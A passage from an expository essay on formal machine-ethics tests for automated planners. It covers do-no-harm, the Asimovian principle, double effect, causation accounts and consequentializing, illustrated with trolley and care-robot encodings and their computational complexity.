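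A milder version could compare sets of harms and reject a plan only if some alternative leads to a proper subset of the plan's harms. In the switch case, the two sets are {man=dead} and {men=dead}. Neither is a subset of the other, so the bystander may pull the lever or leave it alone. This version still requires an agent to prevent a harm when it can do so without causing another.

Weld and Etzioni's constraints run into the same difficulty if events other than the agent's actions can change the world. Suppose dont-disturb protects the lives of both the man and the five. Everyone is alive at the start, so whatever the bystander does violates one of the constraints. If only the agent could change the world, it could always satisfy every constraint by doing nothing.

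### The cost of checking

Checking a plan against do-no-harm is co-NP-complete. Showing that a plan is impermissible only requires naming one harmful fact in its final state and a set of actions to skip. A program can then quickly run the shortened plan and confirm that the fact is no longer true. Finding the right set is difficult because a plan with n actions has 2ⁿ subsets.

To prove that the question is as hard as any other in its class, Lindner and colleagues start from a standard hard problem called 3SAT. It gives a list of clauses, each made up of three parts joined by "or", where each part is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some way of making the variables true or false satisfies every clause. The construction is easier to follow if the harm is a patient's pain:

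1. Every variable is false at the start, and the plan has one action for each variable that makes it true. Skipping some of these actions leaves their variables false, so every assignment corresponds to a choice of actions to skip.
2. The plan then has one action for each clause, which marks the clause as satisfied if any of its parts is true.
3. The patient is in pain from the start. The next action reaches the goal and also ends the pain if every clause is marked. (In the printed proof this action causes the harm instead of ending it, which must be a misprint.)
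4. The last action causes the pain again.

The full plan always ends with the patient in pain. The only way to avoid this is to skip the last action and set the variables so that every clause is satisfied, so the plan is impermissible exactly when the 3SAT problem has a solution. For example, suppose the problem has just two shorter clauses, "a or b" and "not a or not b". If the agent performs both variable actions, the second clause fails. If it skips the action for b, both clauses are satisfied, and also skipping the last action leaves the patient free of pain.

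Checking the Asimovian principle is PSPACE-complete, like checking the utilitarian test. A program can do it with polynomial memory by taking each harmful fact in the final state and using a planner to look for any route to a state without it. The proof of PSPACE-hardness starts with any planning problem whose goal is a single proposition, and assigns a utility of −1 to that proposition being false and 0 to everything else. If the proposition is false at the start, doing nothing is impermissible exactly when the planning problem has a solution.

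In Benninger's experiments on four small puzzles, an ordinary planner found plans of five to eight steps, all of which crashed the train or killed the cat. The do-no-harm plans took nine or ten steps in two of the puzzles and 22 in the others. A plan with 22 actions has 4,194,304 subsets, but in the third puzzle three of the program's five versions still found such a plan in less than a second. The fourth puzzle was the same except for an additional train crash that the player could not prevent. Two of those three versions now needed 12 to 15 minutes, and the program's other three versions did not finish within an hour.

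The unavoidable crash makes so much difference because a program must check every subset to show that a plan did not cause a harm, but needs only one suitable subset to show that it did. Skipping the whole plan is often enough to show that it did, and two of Benninger's versions try that first.

### Side effects on other agents

The do-no-harm and Asimovian principles cover only facts to which somebody has assigned a negative utility. Klassen and colleagues avoid the need for such ratings by counting the goals that a plan makes unreachable for other agents. They also define a stricter measure, under which a plan has a "policy side effect" on another agent if that agent can no longer reach its goal by the routine it would have followed, even if another way remains. In their example, a robot truck cleans up some of its oil, and a raccoon can then reach the fountain but not by its original path.

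A planner can find the plan that changes the fewest propositions if the task is translated into an ordinary planning problem in which some actions have a cost. When the agent has reached its goal, it takes a special action that ends the original plan. It must then take one of two bookkeeping actions for each proposition that the goal does not mention. One has a cost of 0 and is possible only if the proposition is the same as at the start, and the other has a cost of 1 and is possible only if the proposition has changed. The plan with the lowest total cost therefore has the fewest side effects. To preserve other agents' goals, the planner saves a copy of the final state and tries to reach each goal from that copy.

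Klassen and colleagues tested these translations on twelve problems. Planning to avoid side effects took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning. In the problem with the truck, preserving the animals' goals raised the planning time from half a second to 38 seconds.

These measures compare the final state with the initial one, which works because classical planning has no exogenous events. Klassen and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier AI safety research that an agent penalised for any difference from the initial state will resist all change, including natural change and the actions of others. A care robot penalised this way would have a reason to stop a recovering patient from getting out of bed. It would lose that reason if the outcome were compared with what would have happened had the robot waited, because the patient would have got up anyway.

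Some side effects change only what people believe. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith's *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)* (2022) describes a way to avoid some harmful effects of this kind in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. For example, if a robot moves the painkillers to another shelf, a nurse may look in the wrong place even though she can still reach them. The care robot's five propositions cannot represent her mistake.

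Planning models written by hand for one task often lack the propositions needed to describe side effects. Klassen and colleagues expect models learned from data to describe more of the world, and therefore more side effects. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* argues that incompletely specified goals may become an important problem for planners that use learned models.

### Harm that heals

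The do-no-harm principle examines only the harms in the final state, so it allows an agent to cause harm that it later repairs. A surgeon has to do this. Let *ill* and *wound* be harmful propositions, and suppose that an operation consists of three actions:

incise = ⟨{ill}, {wound}, {wound}, ∅⟩

remove = ⟨{ill, wound}, ∅, ∅, {ill}⟩

close = ⟨{wound}, ∅, ∅, {wound}⟩

The state changes from {ill} to {ill, wound}, then to {wound}, and finally to ∅, in which neither harm is present.

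| Test | What it examines | Verdict on the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Definition 4 of STRIPS-VFR | what each action adds | forbidden |
| dont-disturb(¬wound) | every state | forbidden |
| restore(¬wound) | the final state | permitted |
| Do-no-harm | the final state | permitted |
| Asimovian principle | the final state | permitted |

The tests that permit the operation do not permit the surgeon to leave the wound open, because the surgeon could close it. Of the five, only the Asimovian principle forbids leaving the patient ill.

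Judging every state is appropriate for conditions that must never occur, even briefly. Steinmetz et al. (2022), in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, develop planners that learn to recognise states from which the forbidden condition is inevitable. Benninger suggests that do-no-harm should also forbid temporary harm that the agent could avoid. He finds it unintuitive to permit such harm. Forbidding it could also make search faster, because a planner could discard harmful states immediately, but it would rule out surgery.

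Judging a plan only by its final state permits too much. Suppose a robot breaks a healthy patient's arm and then sets it perfectly. The final state is the same as the initial one, so the plan passes all three tests that permit the operation. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the modeller can add a record of such harm, for example a proposition *was-broken* that becomes true when the arm breaks and stays true. Do-no-harm then forbids the plan, because *was-broken* would stay false without it. But a similar record, *was-wounded*, would also rule out the operation. Do-no-harm therefore treats the operation and the arm-breaking alike, with or without such records.

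The milder version of the Asimovian principle, which compares sets of harms, can distinguish breaking and setting an arm from performing an operation. If past harms are recorded, breaking and setting the arm leaves {was-broken}, while doing nothing leaves no harm, so the rule rejects the plan. The operation leaves {was-wounded} and doing nothing leaves {ill}. Neither set contains the other, so the rule permits the operation, unless a drug could cure the patient without a wound. However, the rule would also permit major surgery for a trivial complaint, because it does not measure how bad each harm is. It would also permit a surgeon to remove a kidney from one patient against his will to cure another, since the first patient's wound and the second's illness are different harms.

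## Means, side effects and intentions

A surgeon who takes a kidney from an unwilling patient to cure someone else uses the first patient's injury as a means to the cure. Many people think this is worse than causing an equally serious injury as a side effect of a cure. Under the doctrine of double effect, people may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good even though they may not cause it as a means to the same good (*Doctrine of Double Effect*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The name comes from Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. *Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that Aquinas thought one act can have two effects, and that someone who kills an attacker may intend only to save his own life.

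### The five conditions

Lindner and colleagues turn the doctrine into a test for plans. A plan π with final state sₙ is permissible if it meets all five conditions.

| Condition | Formal test |
|---|---|
| 1. No bad acts | u(a) ≥ 0 for every action a in π |
| 2. A good aim | u(f) > 0 for at least one goal fact f |
| 3. No bad aim | u(f) ≥ 0 for every goal fact f |
| 4. No instrumental harm | no fact f with u(f) < 0 that is true in sₙ is a means to a goal fact |
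| 5. Good on balance | u(sₙ) > 0 |

The conditions on aims treat the goal as a complete list of what the agent intends. The ban on instrumental harm needs a definition of "means". A fact m is a means to a goal fact e if e is true in sₙ and

deleting m from the effects of some set of actions in π makes e false in the final state

The do-no-harm principle skips whole actions, whereas this test keeps the actions and deletes a single effect. Like do-no-harm, it has to try every set of actions, because deleting the effect from only one action, or from all of them, can miss that the effect matters. If a plan switches on a lamp and lights a candle to make an object visible, deleting "the room is lit" from only one of these actions leaves the object visible. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, the light ends up the same with both presses as with neither, so the test has to delete the effect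 of just one press to show that pressing matters.

### The footbridge

In the footbridge case, a trolley is heading for five people. A bystander can stop it only by pushing a big man off a bridge onto the track, which kills him. Lindner and colleagues model the case with two variables. *Man* can be onBridge or deadOnTrack, and *men*, which stands for the five, can be alive or dead.

```
push:     requires man=onBridge
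          man:=deadOnTrack
advance:  if man=onBridge, then men:=dead
```

The trolley's *advance* event occurs at time point 1, and the goal is men=alive. The utilities are 5 for men=alive, −5 for men=dead, 1 for man=onBridge and −1 for man=deadOnTrack. The action *push* has a utility of −1. The table compares pushing the man with pulling the lever in the switch case.

| Condition | [push] on the footbridge | [pull] at the switch |
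|---|---|---|
| No bad acts | fails, u(push) = −1 | passes, u(pull) = 0 |
| A good aim | passes, u(men=alive) = 5 | passes, u(men=alive) = 5 |
| No bad aim | passes | passes |
| No instrumental harm | fails, because without man:=deadOnTrack the five die | passes, because the five survive whether or not the man dies |
| Good on balance | passes, 5 − 1 = 4 | passes, 5 − 1 = 4 |

Pushing the man fails conditions 1 and 4, and pulling the lever passes all five. This agrees with what most people say about the two cases. The utilitarian test requires both acts and do-no-harm forbids both, so neither distinguishes the two cases.

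The switch case passes a little too easily, however, because the means test deletes effects only from the agent's own actions, and the man's death is an effect of the trolley's event. No harm that comes about through an event can therefore count as a means. Suppose an heir poisons his uncle to get an inheritance. The uncle dies an hour later, and his death brings the heir the money. If the modeller treats the death and the inheritance as events, deleting *uncle dead* from the heir's actions changes nothing, so the death does not count as a means. Deleting the effects of events as well would correct this and still allow the bystander to pull the lever.

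### Where zero lies

The care robot's plan to unlock the cabinet and give the painkiller, [unlock, give], also fails, because it violates three conditions under the earlier utilities of −10 for *pain*, −1 for *open* and 0 for everything else. Its goal, the absence of pain, has a utility of 0, so the robot has no good aim. The final state has a utility of −1. The open cabinet is a harm used as a means, since the robot could not have reached the drug otherwise.

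Locking the cabinet again satisfies the ban on instrumental harm, which covers only harms that are true at the end. But the final state of [unlock, give, lock] has a utility of 0, and the robot still has no good aim. Now suppose the modeller rates *pain* at 0 and its absence at 10. The difference between the two is unchanged, so the utilitarian test gives the same verdicts as before. But [unlock, give, lock] now meets all five conditions of double effect, so whether double effect permits a plan can depend on where the modeller sets zero.

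For the same reason, a robot that fetches coffee acts impermissibly if nobody has given coffee a positive moral utility. The doctrine was meant for plans that do some harm, so the sensible remedy is to apply it only to those.

The balance condition needs a different fix, because it adds up everything in the final state, including facts the agent could not influence. Suppose six people are drowning and the agent can save only one. If each survivor counts as 1 and each death as −1, the final state totals −4, so the rescue fails the condition. A bystander who diverts a trolley from one person to five also produces a total of −4. But if the model includes ten more people who are unaffected, each worth 1, the total rises to 6 and the diversion passes. Comparing the final state with the result of waiting would give the right answer in both cases.

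Like the do-no-harm principle, the ban on instrumental harm does not cover temporary harm. It would allow a robot to twist a visitor's arm until he handed over a key, as long as the pain stopped afterwards and the modeller had not rated the twisting itself as bad.

### The cost of checking for instrumental harm

Checking a plan for instrumental harm is co-NP-complete, like checking do-no-harm. The other four conditions can be checked in polynomial time, so checking the whole doctrine is also co-NP-complete. To prove hardness, Lindner and colleagues adapt their reduction from 3SAT, giving the goal a utility of 2 and the harm a utility of −1. The plan is therefore still good on balance, and whether it is permissible depends only on the ban on instrumental harm.

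A plan can pass do-no-harm and still use harm as a means. Lindner and colleagues show this with an abstract counterexample, which can be illustrated in a hospital ward. A monitor records a normal reading if the lamp is on and the patient is awake, or if the lamp is off and the patient is asleep. The robot's goal is a normal reading. Its only action turns on the lamp and wakes the patient, and waking the patient counts as a harm. At the moment of the reading, a noise in the corridor would wake the patient even if the robot did nothing.

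The plan passes do-no-harm because the patient would end up awake even if the robot did nothing. But waking the patient is a means to the goal, because the reading would not be normal if the robot's action turned on the lamp without waking the patient. The plan therefore relies on the harm, even though the robot would also have got its reading by doing nothing.

### Separating the death from the body

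The verdict on the footbridge depends on a detail of the encoding. The fact man=deadOnTrack combines the man's death with the position of his body, and only the body stops the trolley. A modeller could just as well use two variables, *place* (bridge or track) and *man* (alive or dead):

```
push:     requires place=bridge
          place:=track, man:=dead
advance:  if place=bridge, then men:=dead
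```

If man=dead has a utility of −1, man=alive has 1, both places have 0 and everything else stays the same, the means test gives these results.

| Effect deleted from *push* | Man's place | Man | The five |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | track | dead | alive |
| man:=dead | track | alive | alive |
| place:=track | bridge | dead | dead |

The five would survive without the man's death, so his death is no longer a means. His being on the track is a means, but it has a utility of 0 and so is not a harm. The plan therefore satisfies the ban on instrumental harm, although the same things happen as before.

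Pushing still fails condition 1, because u(push) = −1. But the modeller stipulates that value, and others choose differently. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, hold that pushing someone off a bridge is wrong but that pushing is not wrong in itself. If *push* has a utility of 0, the plan meets all five conditions, and the doctrine of double effect permits the bystander to kill the man. Rating place=track as bad would rule the plan out, but standing on a track is harmless when no trolley is coming.

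Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), Philippa Foot imagined cave explorers trapped by a fat man stuck in the exit while floodwater rises. They have dynamite, and might argue that they intend only to blow him to pieces and merely foresee that he will die. Foot considered this argument absurd because the two events are much too close for the doctrine to separate, but she recognised that it is hard to say what counts as "close".

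McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, points out that the doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive" if an intended means includes only what is strictly necessary for the result. The means test of Lindner and colleagues is this strict, because it can delete the man's death while keeping his body on the track. Delaney, in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, describes the general worry that what looks like an intended bad effect may be an intended neutral effect with a foreseen bad effect close to it. In the split encoding, place=track is the neutral effect and man=dead is the bad one.

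One way to define closeness is to treat two facts as inseparable if, in the circumstances, one never occurs without the other. Deleting the man's death would then also delete his being on the track, and pushing him would again count as using his death. But the same rule would make pulling the lever impermissible. In the switch case, the trolley is never on the side track without the man dying, so deleting his death would send the trolley back towards the five. A useful definition has to connect the death more closely to the push than to the lever, and the planning model has no relation that does this.

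### Using a person

*Actions, intentions, and consequences* (Quinn, 1989) avoids the need for such a definition. Quinn's version of the doctrine counts against any choice in which the agent directly intends to affect someone in a way that will harm them, whether or not the agent intends the harm. Quinn thinks such choices are especially hard to justify because they presume that the victim is available for the agent's purposes.

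A planner could apply this idea if the modeller recorded whom each fact is about. A plan would count as using a person if some fact about that person is a means to the goal and the plan also harms them. The push then counts as using the man in both encodings, because his position is a fact about him. The lever's position is not a fact about anybody, so pulling it does not use the man on the side track. An absolute ban on using people would be too strict, because it would forbid a robot to move a visitor aside to reach a dying patient if doing so bruised the visitor's arm. Quinn's claim that using people is harder to justify suggests requiring a larger surplus of good from such plans instead.

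In Pruss's (2020) narrower version of Quinn's proposal, it is wrong to intentionally cause an effect on an innocent person if the effect is itself a harm and the agent foresees that it will result in death. The explosion in the cave clearly meets this condition, but being on a railway track does not. To forbid the push under this version, a modeller would need another fact, such as the trolley hitting the man.

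Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, test whether a harm is a means to a later good by removing the person instead of the harm. Their program describes a situation in logical formulas, removes every formula that mentions anyone or anything involved in the harm, and checks whether the good still comes about. (The printed equation keeps those formulas and removes the others, which must be a slip, since the text explains the test correctly.) Without the big man, nothing stops the trolley, so his death is a means. Treating his death separately from his body makes no difference, because the formulas for both mention him.

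They tried this on trolley cases with two people on the main track. Switching the trolley passed and pushing the man failed. The means test took about 0.5 seconds for switching and about 0.05 seconds for pushing. This test errs in the opposite direction from Lindner and colleagues' test. Suppose a doctor catches an infection while treating a patient, who then recovers. Without the doctor, the patient would not have recovered, so the test counts the doctor's infection as a means to the recovery. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition is "far from perfect".

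They also sketch a simpler definition for STRIPS. An effect e₁ is a means to e₂ if e₁ is a precondition of one action in the plan and a later action adds e₂. Lindner and colleagues object that different actions may serve different parts of the goal. For example, if the care robot gives a patient a painkiller and then waters the plants, the patient's pain counts as a means to watering the plants. In the footbridge case, nothing counts as a means under this definition, because the plan has only one action.

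### What counts as a cause

All the means tests so far depend on what would have happened if something had been different. Berreby and colleagues trace causes without such counterfactuals. In their program, an event causes its effects, a fact causes any event that has it as a precondition, and causes form chains. They argue for this approach with a standard example in which Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw another. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, even though it would have broken without her.

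Berreby and colleagues define prevention separately, because what matters in a rescue is something that did not happen. One event prevents a second if it removes, directly or through a chain of events, a condition the second needed, while everything else the second needed was in place. An act is impermissible if it causes a bad event that in turn causes a good one or prevents another bad one. On the footbridge, the push leads to a crash that kills the man, and that crash prevents another crash that would have killed the five.

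This works because the modeller has written one event, *crash*, that both kills the man and stops the train. If a collision stopped the train and the man's death followed as a separate event, the death would prevent nothing and the collision would not violate anyone's right to life, so the push would pass the test. Tracing causes forwards is therefore as vulnerable to the closeness problem as deleting effects is.

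Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, take the opposite approach. Following Judea Pearl's work on causal models, they ask what would have happened if a different event had occurred. Their earlier program used separate labels for intentional and unintentional killing. Berreby and colleagues objected that such labels build the moral verdict into the description of the case, so the program does not have to derive it. Counterfactuals remove the need for the labels, but asking what would have happened without an act gives the wrong answer about Suzy.

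*Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general definition of causation for planning models with simultaneous events. It formalises the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, under which a condition is a cause of an outcome if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome.

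In the main example, a loudspeaker factory and a medicine factory release waste water into a lake, and either release is enough to shut down a village's water supply. If both start production at the same time, the villagers would have lost their water even if only one had, so neither factory is a cause under the ordinary "but for" test, but both are under the NESS test. If the loudspeaker factory starts a few hours earlier, it alone is the cause, because its waste had already passed the threshold. The NESS test also counts two simultaneous fatal shots as causes of the victim's death, whereas do-no-harm excused each shooter. It would also count a shot that coincided with a fatal stroke, since it does not distinguish people from other causes.

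| Account | What counts as a cause or a means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lindner and colleagues | a fact without which the goal fails | misses a death that is separate from the body |
| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | a fact about people or things without which the good fails | includes harms to helpers |
| Berreby and colleagues | an earlier link in a chain of events and preconditions | depends on how the modeller divides events |
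| Sarmiento and colleagues | a necessary part of a sufficient set of actual conditions | needs an addition to cover rescues |

The last weakness appears when the NESS test is applied to the trolley problem. The test identifies the event that made a fact true, but the five people were alive from the start, so neither pulling the lever nor pushing the man made them alive. A program therefore also needs a definition of prevention. The test also does not solve the problem of closeness. The trolley stops because a body is on the track, and the man's death is not a necessary part of that condition.

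Sarmiento and colleagues give a good reason for splitting the facts. They criticise encodings that make a death an immediate effect of pulling the lever, because this makes pulling it resemble shooting someone. They recommend that the agent's action affect only the trolley's movement. By the same standard, *push* should only move the man, and the trolley should kill him. The encoding that gives the intuitive verdict on the footbridge is therefore less accurate.

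### What a goal list leaves out

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord write that a planner's intentions are "trivially" known, because somebody has given it an explicit goal. They reject inferring intentions from utilities. Winning a million dollars has a high utility, but most people don't intend to win it, because they know they probably can't. An explicit goal avoids that mistake but leaves out other things.

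*Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) argues that a reason to take a means is a reason to take it for the sake of the end, and not merely to perform the act. Suppose the care robot's goal contains both *pain gone* and *ward quiet*, and it gives a noisy patient a sedating painkiller. The goal does not record whether the robot chose the drug to help the patient or to silence her. A planner could store a link from each action to the goal facts it serves, but these links would describe how the program built the plan, and two programs could build the same plan in different ways.

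The goal also leaves out why the agent prefers one plan to another. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but the second car has learned to like killing dogs. They conclude that only the first complies with the doctrine. If both cars had the goal *person unharmed*, and the second used *dog dead* only to choose among plans, both would get the same verdict under the conditions of Lindner and colleagues. A modeller can therefore hide a bad aim by moving it from the goal to the tie-breaking rule.

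### Whether intentions matter

A test of permissibility may not need to detect such differences. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), T. M. Scanlon denied that an agent's intentions generally determine whether an act is permissible. *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Wołk, 2025) discusses two of his examples, both of which draw on Judith Jarvis Thomson. In one, a dying patient wants the only drug that will relieve her pain, but the drug will also kill her. It seems strange that the doctor may give it if he aims at relief but must leave her in pain if he aims at her death. In the other, an air force commander asks the prime minister whether he may bomb a munitions factory. The raid will also kill civilians and so weaken support for the war. The prime minister would not answer that it depends on the commander's intention.

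Scanlon thinks intentions still matter to ethics because they affect whether the agent deserves blame and what he calls the meaning of an act, its significance for the people involved. The doctor who wants the patient dead may deserve blame for a permissible act. On this view, the two cars act equally permissibly, and the one that likes killing dogs has a flaw that doesn't affect permissibility.

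*Possible intentions and the doctrine of double effect* (Frugé, 2019) examines a reply by William FitzPatrick. FitzPatrick holds that an act is permissible if some sufficiently good end could justify it without anyone having to intend harm as a means. Permissibility then depends on whether a good agent could do the act for that reason, not on what the particular agent intends. On this view, the raid on the factory is permissible whatever the pilot intends.

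This is easy to express in a planning model. A program would look for any goal under which the plan passes, instead of testing the plan against the agent's actual goal. Bombing the factory passes with the goal *factory destroyed*, even if the pilot's goal was *civilians dead*. In the original footbridge encoding, men=alive is the only good fact in the final state, so any acceptable goal must include it, and the push fails under every such goal.

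Frugé objects that there is no reason to favour possible good intentions over possible bad ones. If one possible good intention makes an act permissible, one possible bad intention should make it impermissible, so the raid would be both permissible and impermissible. The objection is weaker if FitzPatrick's principle is about justifications. One good argument is enough to justify an act even if there are also bad arguments for it, just as a faulty proof does not refute a theorem.

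Scanlon's examples are not decisive either. Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, agrees with him that intentions do not in themselves affect permissibility, but criticizes the best-known arguments for this view, including the argument that it would be odd to consider one's own intentions when deciding what to do. Markoč thinks the strongest evidence for it is that attempts to show that intentions matter have failed.

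A programmer who sides with Scanlon can still distinguish the footbridge from the switch. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use one condition that forbids intending a bad effect and another that forbids a bad effect from causing any good effect. The causal condition does not involve the agent's goal. In their program, both cases pass the conditions on intention, and only the causal condition rules out the push.

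## Wrong acts, promises and the past

The first condition of double effect is that every action in the plan has a moral utility of at least zero. Lindner and colleagues also treat this condition as a separate test, which they call the deontological principle. Outcomes don't affect the result, so a plan that includes pushing the man off the footbridge fails however many people it would save.

This is the easiest of their tests to run. A program looks up one number for each action, so the time grows in proportion to the length of the plan, and the program never has to consider an alternative plan. But the check is quick because the modeller has already decided how good or bad each action is, and nothing in the model explains why pushing is wrong.

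A single number for each action also leaves out the circumstances. Whether it is a lie to say that the medicine cabinet is locked depends on whether the cabinet is locked. The modeller can split the statement into two actions:

sayTruly = ⟨{locked}, ∅, {told}, ∅⟩

sayFalsely = ⟨∅, {locked}, {told}, ∅⟩

Only *sayFalsely* then gets a negative number.

Promises are harder to model. Suppose somebody has promised to return a book by Friday and does nothing all week. The plan consists of five empty actions, and none of them is bad in itself. Rating the empty action as bad would make all waiting wrong, even for people who never promised anything. This week of waiting is wrong because of the promise, which was made before the week began.

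### Writing the past into the state

A STRIPS state contains only what is true now, and different histories can lead to the same state. If the care robot persuades a patient to take her painkiller, the final state may be {key, open, dosed} whether it told her the truth or a lie. The standard fix is to add a permanent fact, like *was-broken*, which recorded a broken arm after it had healed. Here, every lie adds the fact *lied*, which no action deletes.

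A single permanent fact can record that the robot has lied, but not how many times. If the robot lied yesterday, *lied* is true in today's initial state and in every state the robot can reach. Another lie doesn't change that fact, so the utilitarian and do-no-harm tests permit it and every lie after it. The modeller can prevent this by using a separate proposition for each lie or a variable that counts them. Definition 4 of STRIPS-VFR doesn't need this fix, because it forbids adding an unacceptable proposition even if it is already true.

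Permanent facts can also cover broken promises. Let promising add *promised*, and let an exogenous event occur at the end of Friday:

```
if promised and not returned, then broken
```

If *broken* has a utility of −1 and nothing else is at stake, the utilitarian test requires the borrower to return the book. Under do-no-harm, the result oddly depends on whether the promise is part of the plan. If the promise came before the plan began, the borrower may keep the book, because skipping actions in the plan cannot prevent the breach. If the plan includes the promise, keeping the book is impermissible, but only because the borrower could have avoided the breach by not promising.

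Philosophers call this way of rewriting a moral theory "consequentializing". Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes James Dreier's recipe, which counts anything morally relevant about an act under the theory as part of the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise is a bad consequence. Portmore (2007) argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* that the method works for any plausible theory.

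An old objection to this repair is that it gets the explanation backwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross both held that broken promises are bad only because it is wrong to break them. The planning model supports this objection to some extent. A modeller puts *lied* on the add lists of the actions he or she already regards as lies, and rates that fact as bad because lying is wrong. The modeller still stipulates a moral judgement, but about a fact instead of an action. The repair is nevertheless useful in practice because it lets a planner weigh a lie against other facts and lets an old promise affect what happens later.

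### What a ranking of outcomes cannot represent

Brown denies that every theory can be consequentialized, even when the outcome of an act is taken to be an entire possible world, including its past. For Brown, a theory is consequentialist if a single ranking of worlds settles every choice, so that an act is right exactly when its world is at least as good as that of every alternative. The ranking must be transitive and must compare any two worlds. Brown proves that a theory has this form if and only if it meets three conditions.

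| Condition | What it requires | A view that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent neutrality | If two agents face the same alternatives, the same ones are right for both | Nobody may violate a right, even to prevent more violations by others |
| No moral dilemmas | At least one alternative is always right | Several absolute bans that can clash |
| Dominance | If x is right and y is wrong in one choice, y is wrong in every choice that includes x | Satisficing |

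Dominance is the least obvious of these. Suppose an act is right if it produces at least 80% of the well-being that the best alternative would produce. If three acts would produce 100, 80 and 120, the minimum is 96, so the first is right and the second is wrong. If the third would produce 60 instead, the minimum falls to 80, and the second becomes right although the first is still available. A single ranking would have to place the second act both below the first and level with it.

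The utilitarian plan test has the form that Brown describes, because it ranks final states by a sum of numbers. Some reachable state always has the highest sum, whatever facts about history the modeller adds. The test therefore cannot reproduce the Asimovian principle, which leaves the bystander at the switch with no permissible plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two replies that defend consequentializing. Dreier considers theories with such dilemmas implausible. Martin Peterson would allow circular rankings, with A above B, B above C and C above A, so that every option is worse than some other. Sums of real numbers cannot form such a circle, so only Dreier's reply is available for a planner that ranks states this way.

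### One lie to prevent five

Many people think it is wrong to lie even to prevent several lies by others. Scheffler (1985) calls such a rule against lying an agent-centred restriction. Roughly, violating such a restriction is sometimes wrong even when it would reduce the total number of violations and have no other morally relevant effect.

Suppose five salespeople are about to enter a ward, where each will tell a patient a lie. The care robot can send them away only by falsely telling them that visiting hours are over. Its action *mislead* adds the facts *gone* and *robot lied*. An event then adds one fact for each salesperson's lie, unless *gone* is true. The verdict on the robot's lie depends on how the modeller records and rates the lies.

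| Encoding | Utility if the robot lies | Utility if it waits | Utilitarian test | Do-no-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared fact, *somebody lied*, worth −1 | −1 | −1 | lie permitted | lie permitted |
| One fact per lie, each worth −1 | −1 | −5 | lie required | lie forbidden |
| The robot's lie worth −6, the others −1 each | −6 | −5 | lie forbidden | lie forbidden |
| The robot's lie worth −1, the others 0 | −1 | 0 | lie forbidden | lie forbidden |

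The do-no-harm principle permits the lie in the first encoding because *somebody lied* would also be true if the robot skipped its action. The deontological test forbids the lie in all four encodings, as long as *mislead* has a negative utility. That test rates only the agent's own actions, so it doesn't rate the salespeople's lies, which are events.

The third encoding forbids the lie only when there are few salespeople. With seven, waiting would have a utility of −7, and the robot would have to lie. The fourth never requires the lie, but it gives the robot no reason to stop the salespeople by honest means, such as asking them to leave. Dreier's method for encoding an absolute ban avoids both problems by giving the forbidden act "lexical" priority. The planner compares the robot's own lies first and considers other people's lies only to break a tie.

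This requires each agent to have its own ranking. If a second robot could stop the first from lying only by telling a lie itself, each would have to rank its own lie as worse. Brown concludes that such a theory gives each agent something different to maximise, so there is no single good that they all ought to promote. That affects whether the theory counts as consequentialism, but a programmer can still give each robot its own utility function. Howard's *Consequentialism and the Agent’s Point of View* rejects Brown's conclusion and argues that agent-centred restrictions are consistent with a value that is the same for everyone.

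Indexing the facts to the agent is still not enough for a strict ban. Suppose the robot has already queued five false messages to patients, and it can stop them only by telling a technician, falsely, that the mail server has a virus. All six lies are now the robot's own. If each is worth −1, lying to the technician has a utility of −1 and waiting has −5, so the utilitarian test requires the lie. Lexical priority gives the same answer, because it minimises the robot's own lies. A strict ban needs a rule that judges the present act without trading it against the agent's other violations. The deontological test and do-no-harm are both rules of this kind, and both forbid the lie. (If the five messages were still future actions of the robot, there would be no problem, since it could leave them out of its plan.)

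Philosophers disagree about whether a ban should be this strict, though they mostly discuss killing and other violations of rights. As Portmore explains in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, Robert Nozick's "side constraints" forbid an act even when it would minimise the agent's own acts of that kind. *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* also rejects killing one person to stop oneself from killing five, and proposes a view relative to both the agent and the time. In *Constraints You and Your Victims*, Steuwer reaches the same verdict from the relation between an agent and each would-be victim. *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One’s Own Rights Violations* argues instead that people have a duty to violate fewer rights if they would otherwise violate more rights that are at least as stringent. The duty to minimise seems more plausible for the queued messages,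 since a robot that lets five false messages go out to avoid a sixth lie is protecting its own record rather than the patients.

An absolute ban can also have an exception built into it. Portmore's example is a ban on deliberately killing someone who is innocent, poses no threat and does not want to die, unless the killing produces at least 1,000 units of good. A fixed number for each action cannot express this, because whether the ban applies depends on what the killing achieves. The planner would have to simulate the plan and compare its result with the result of waiting.

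### Values over a whole course of events

A model can evaluate the whole sequence of states instead of storing the past in the final state. In *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022) write an agent's values as formulas of linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators for time to propositional logic. A history consists of the states at times 0, 1, …, k.

| Formula | Reading | True at time t if |
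|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | there is a next state and φ is true in it |
| F φ | eventually | φ is true at t or at some later time |
| G φ | always | φ is true at t and at every later time |
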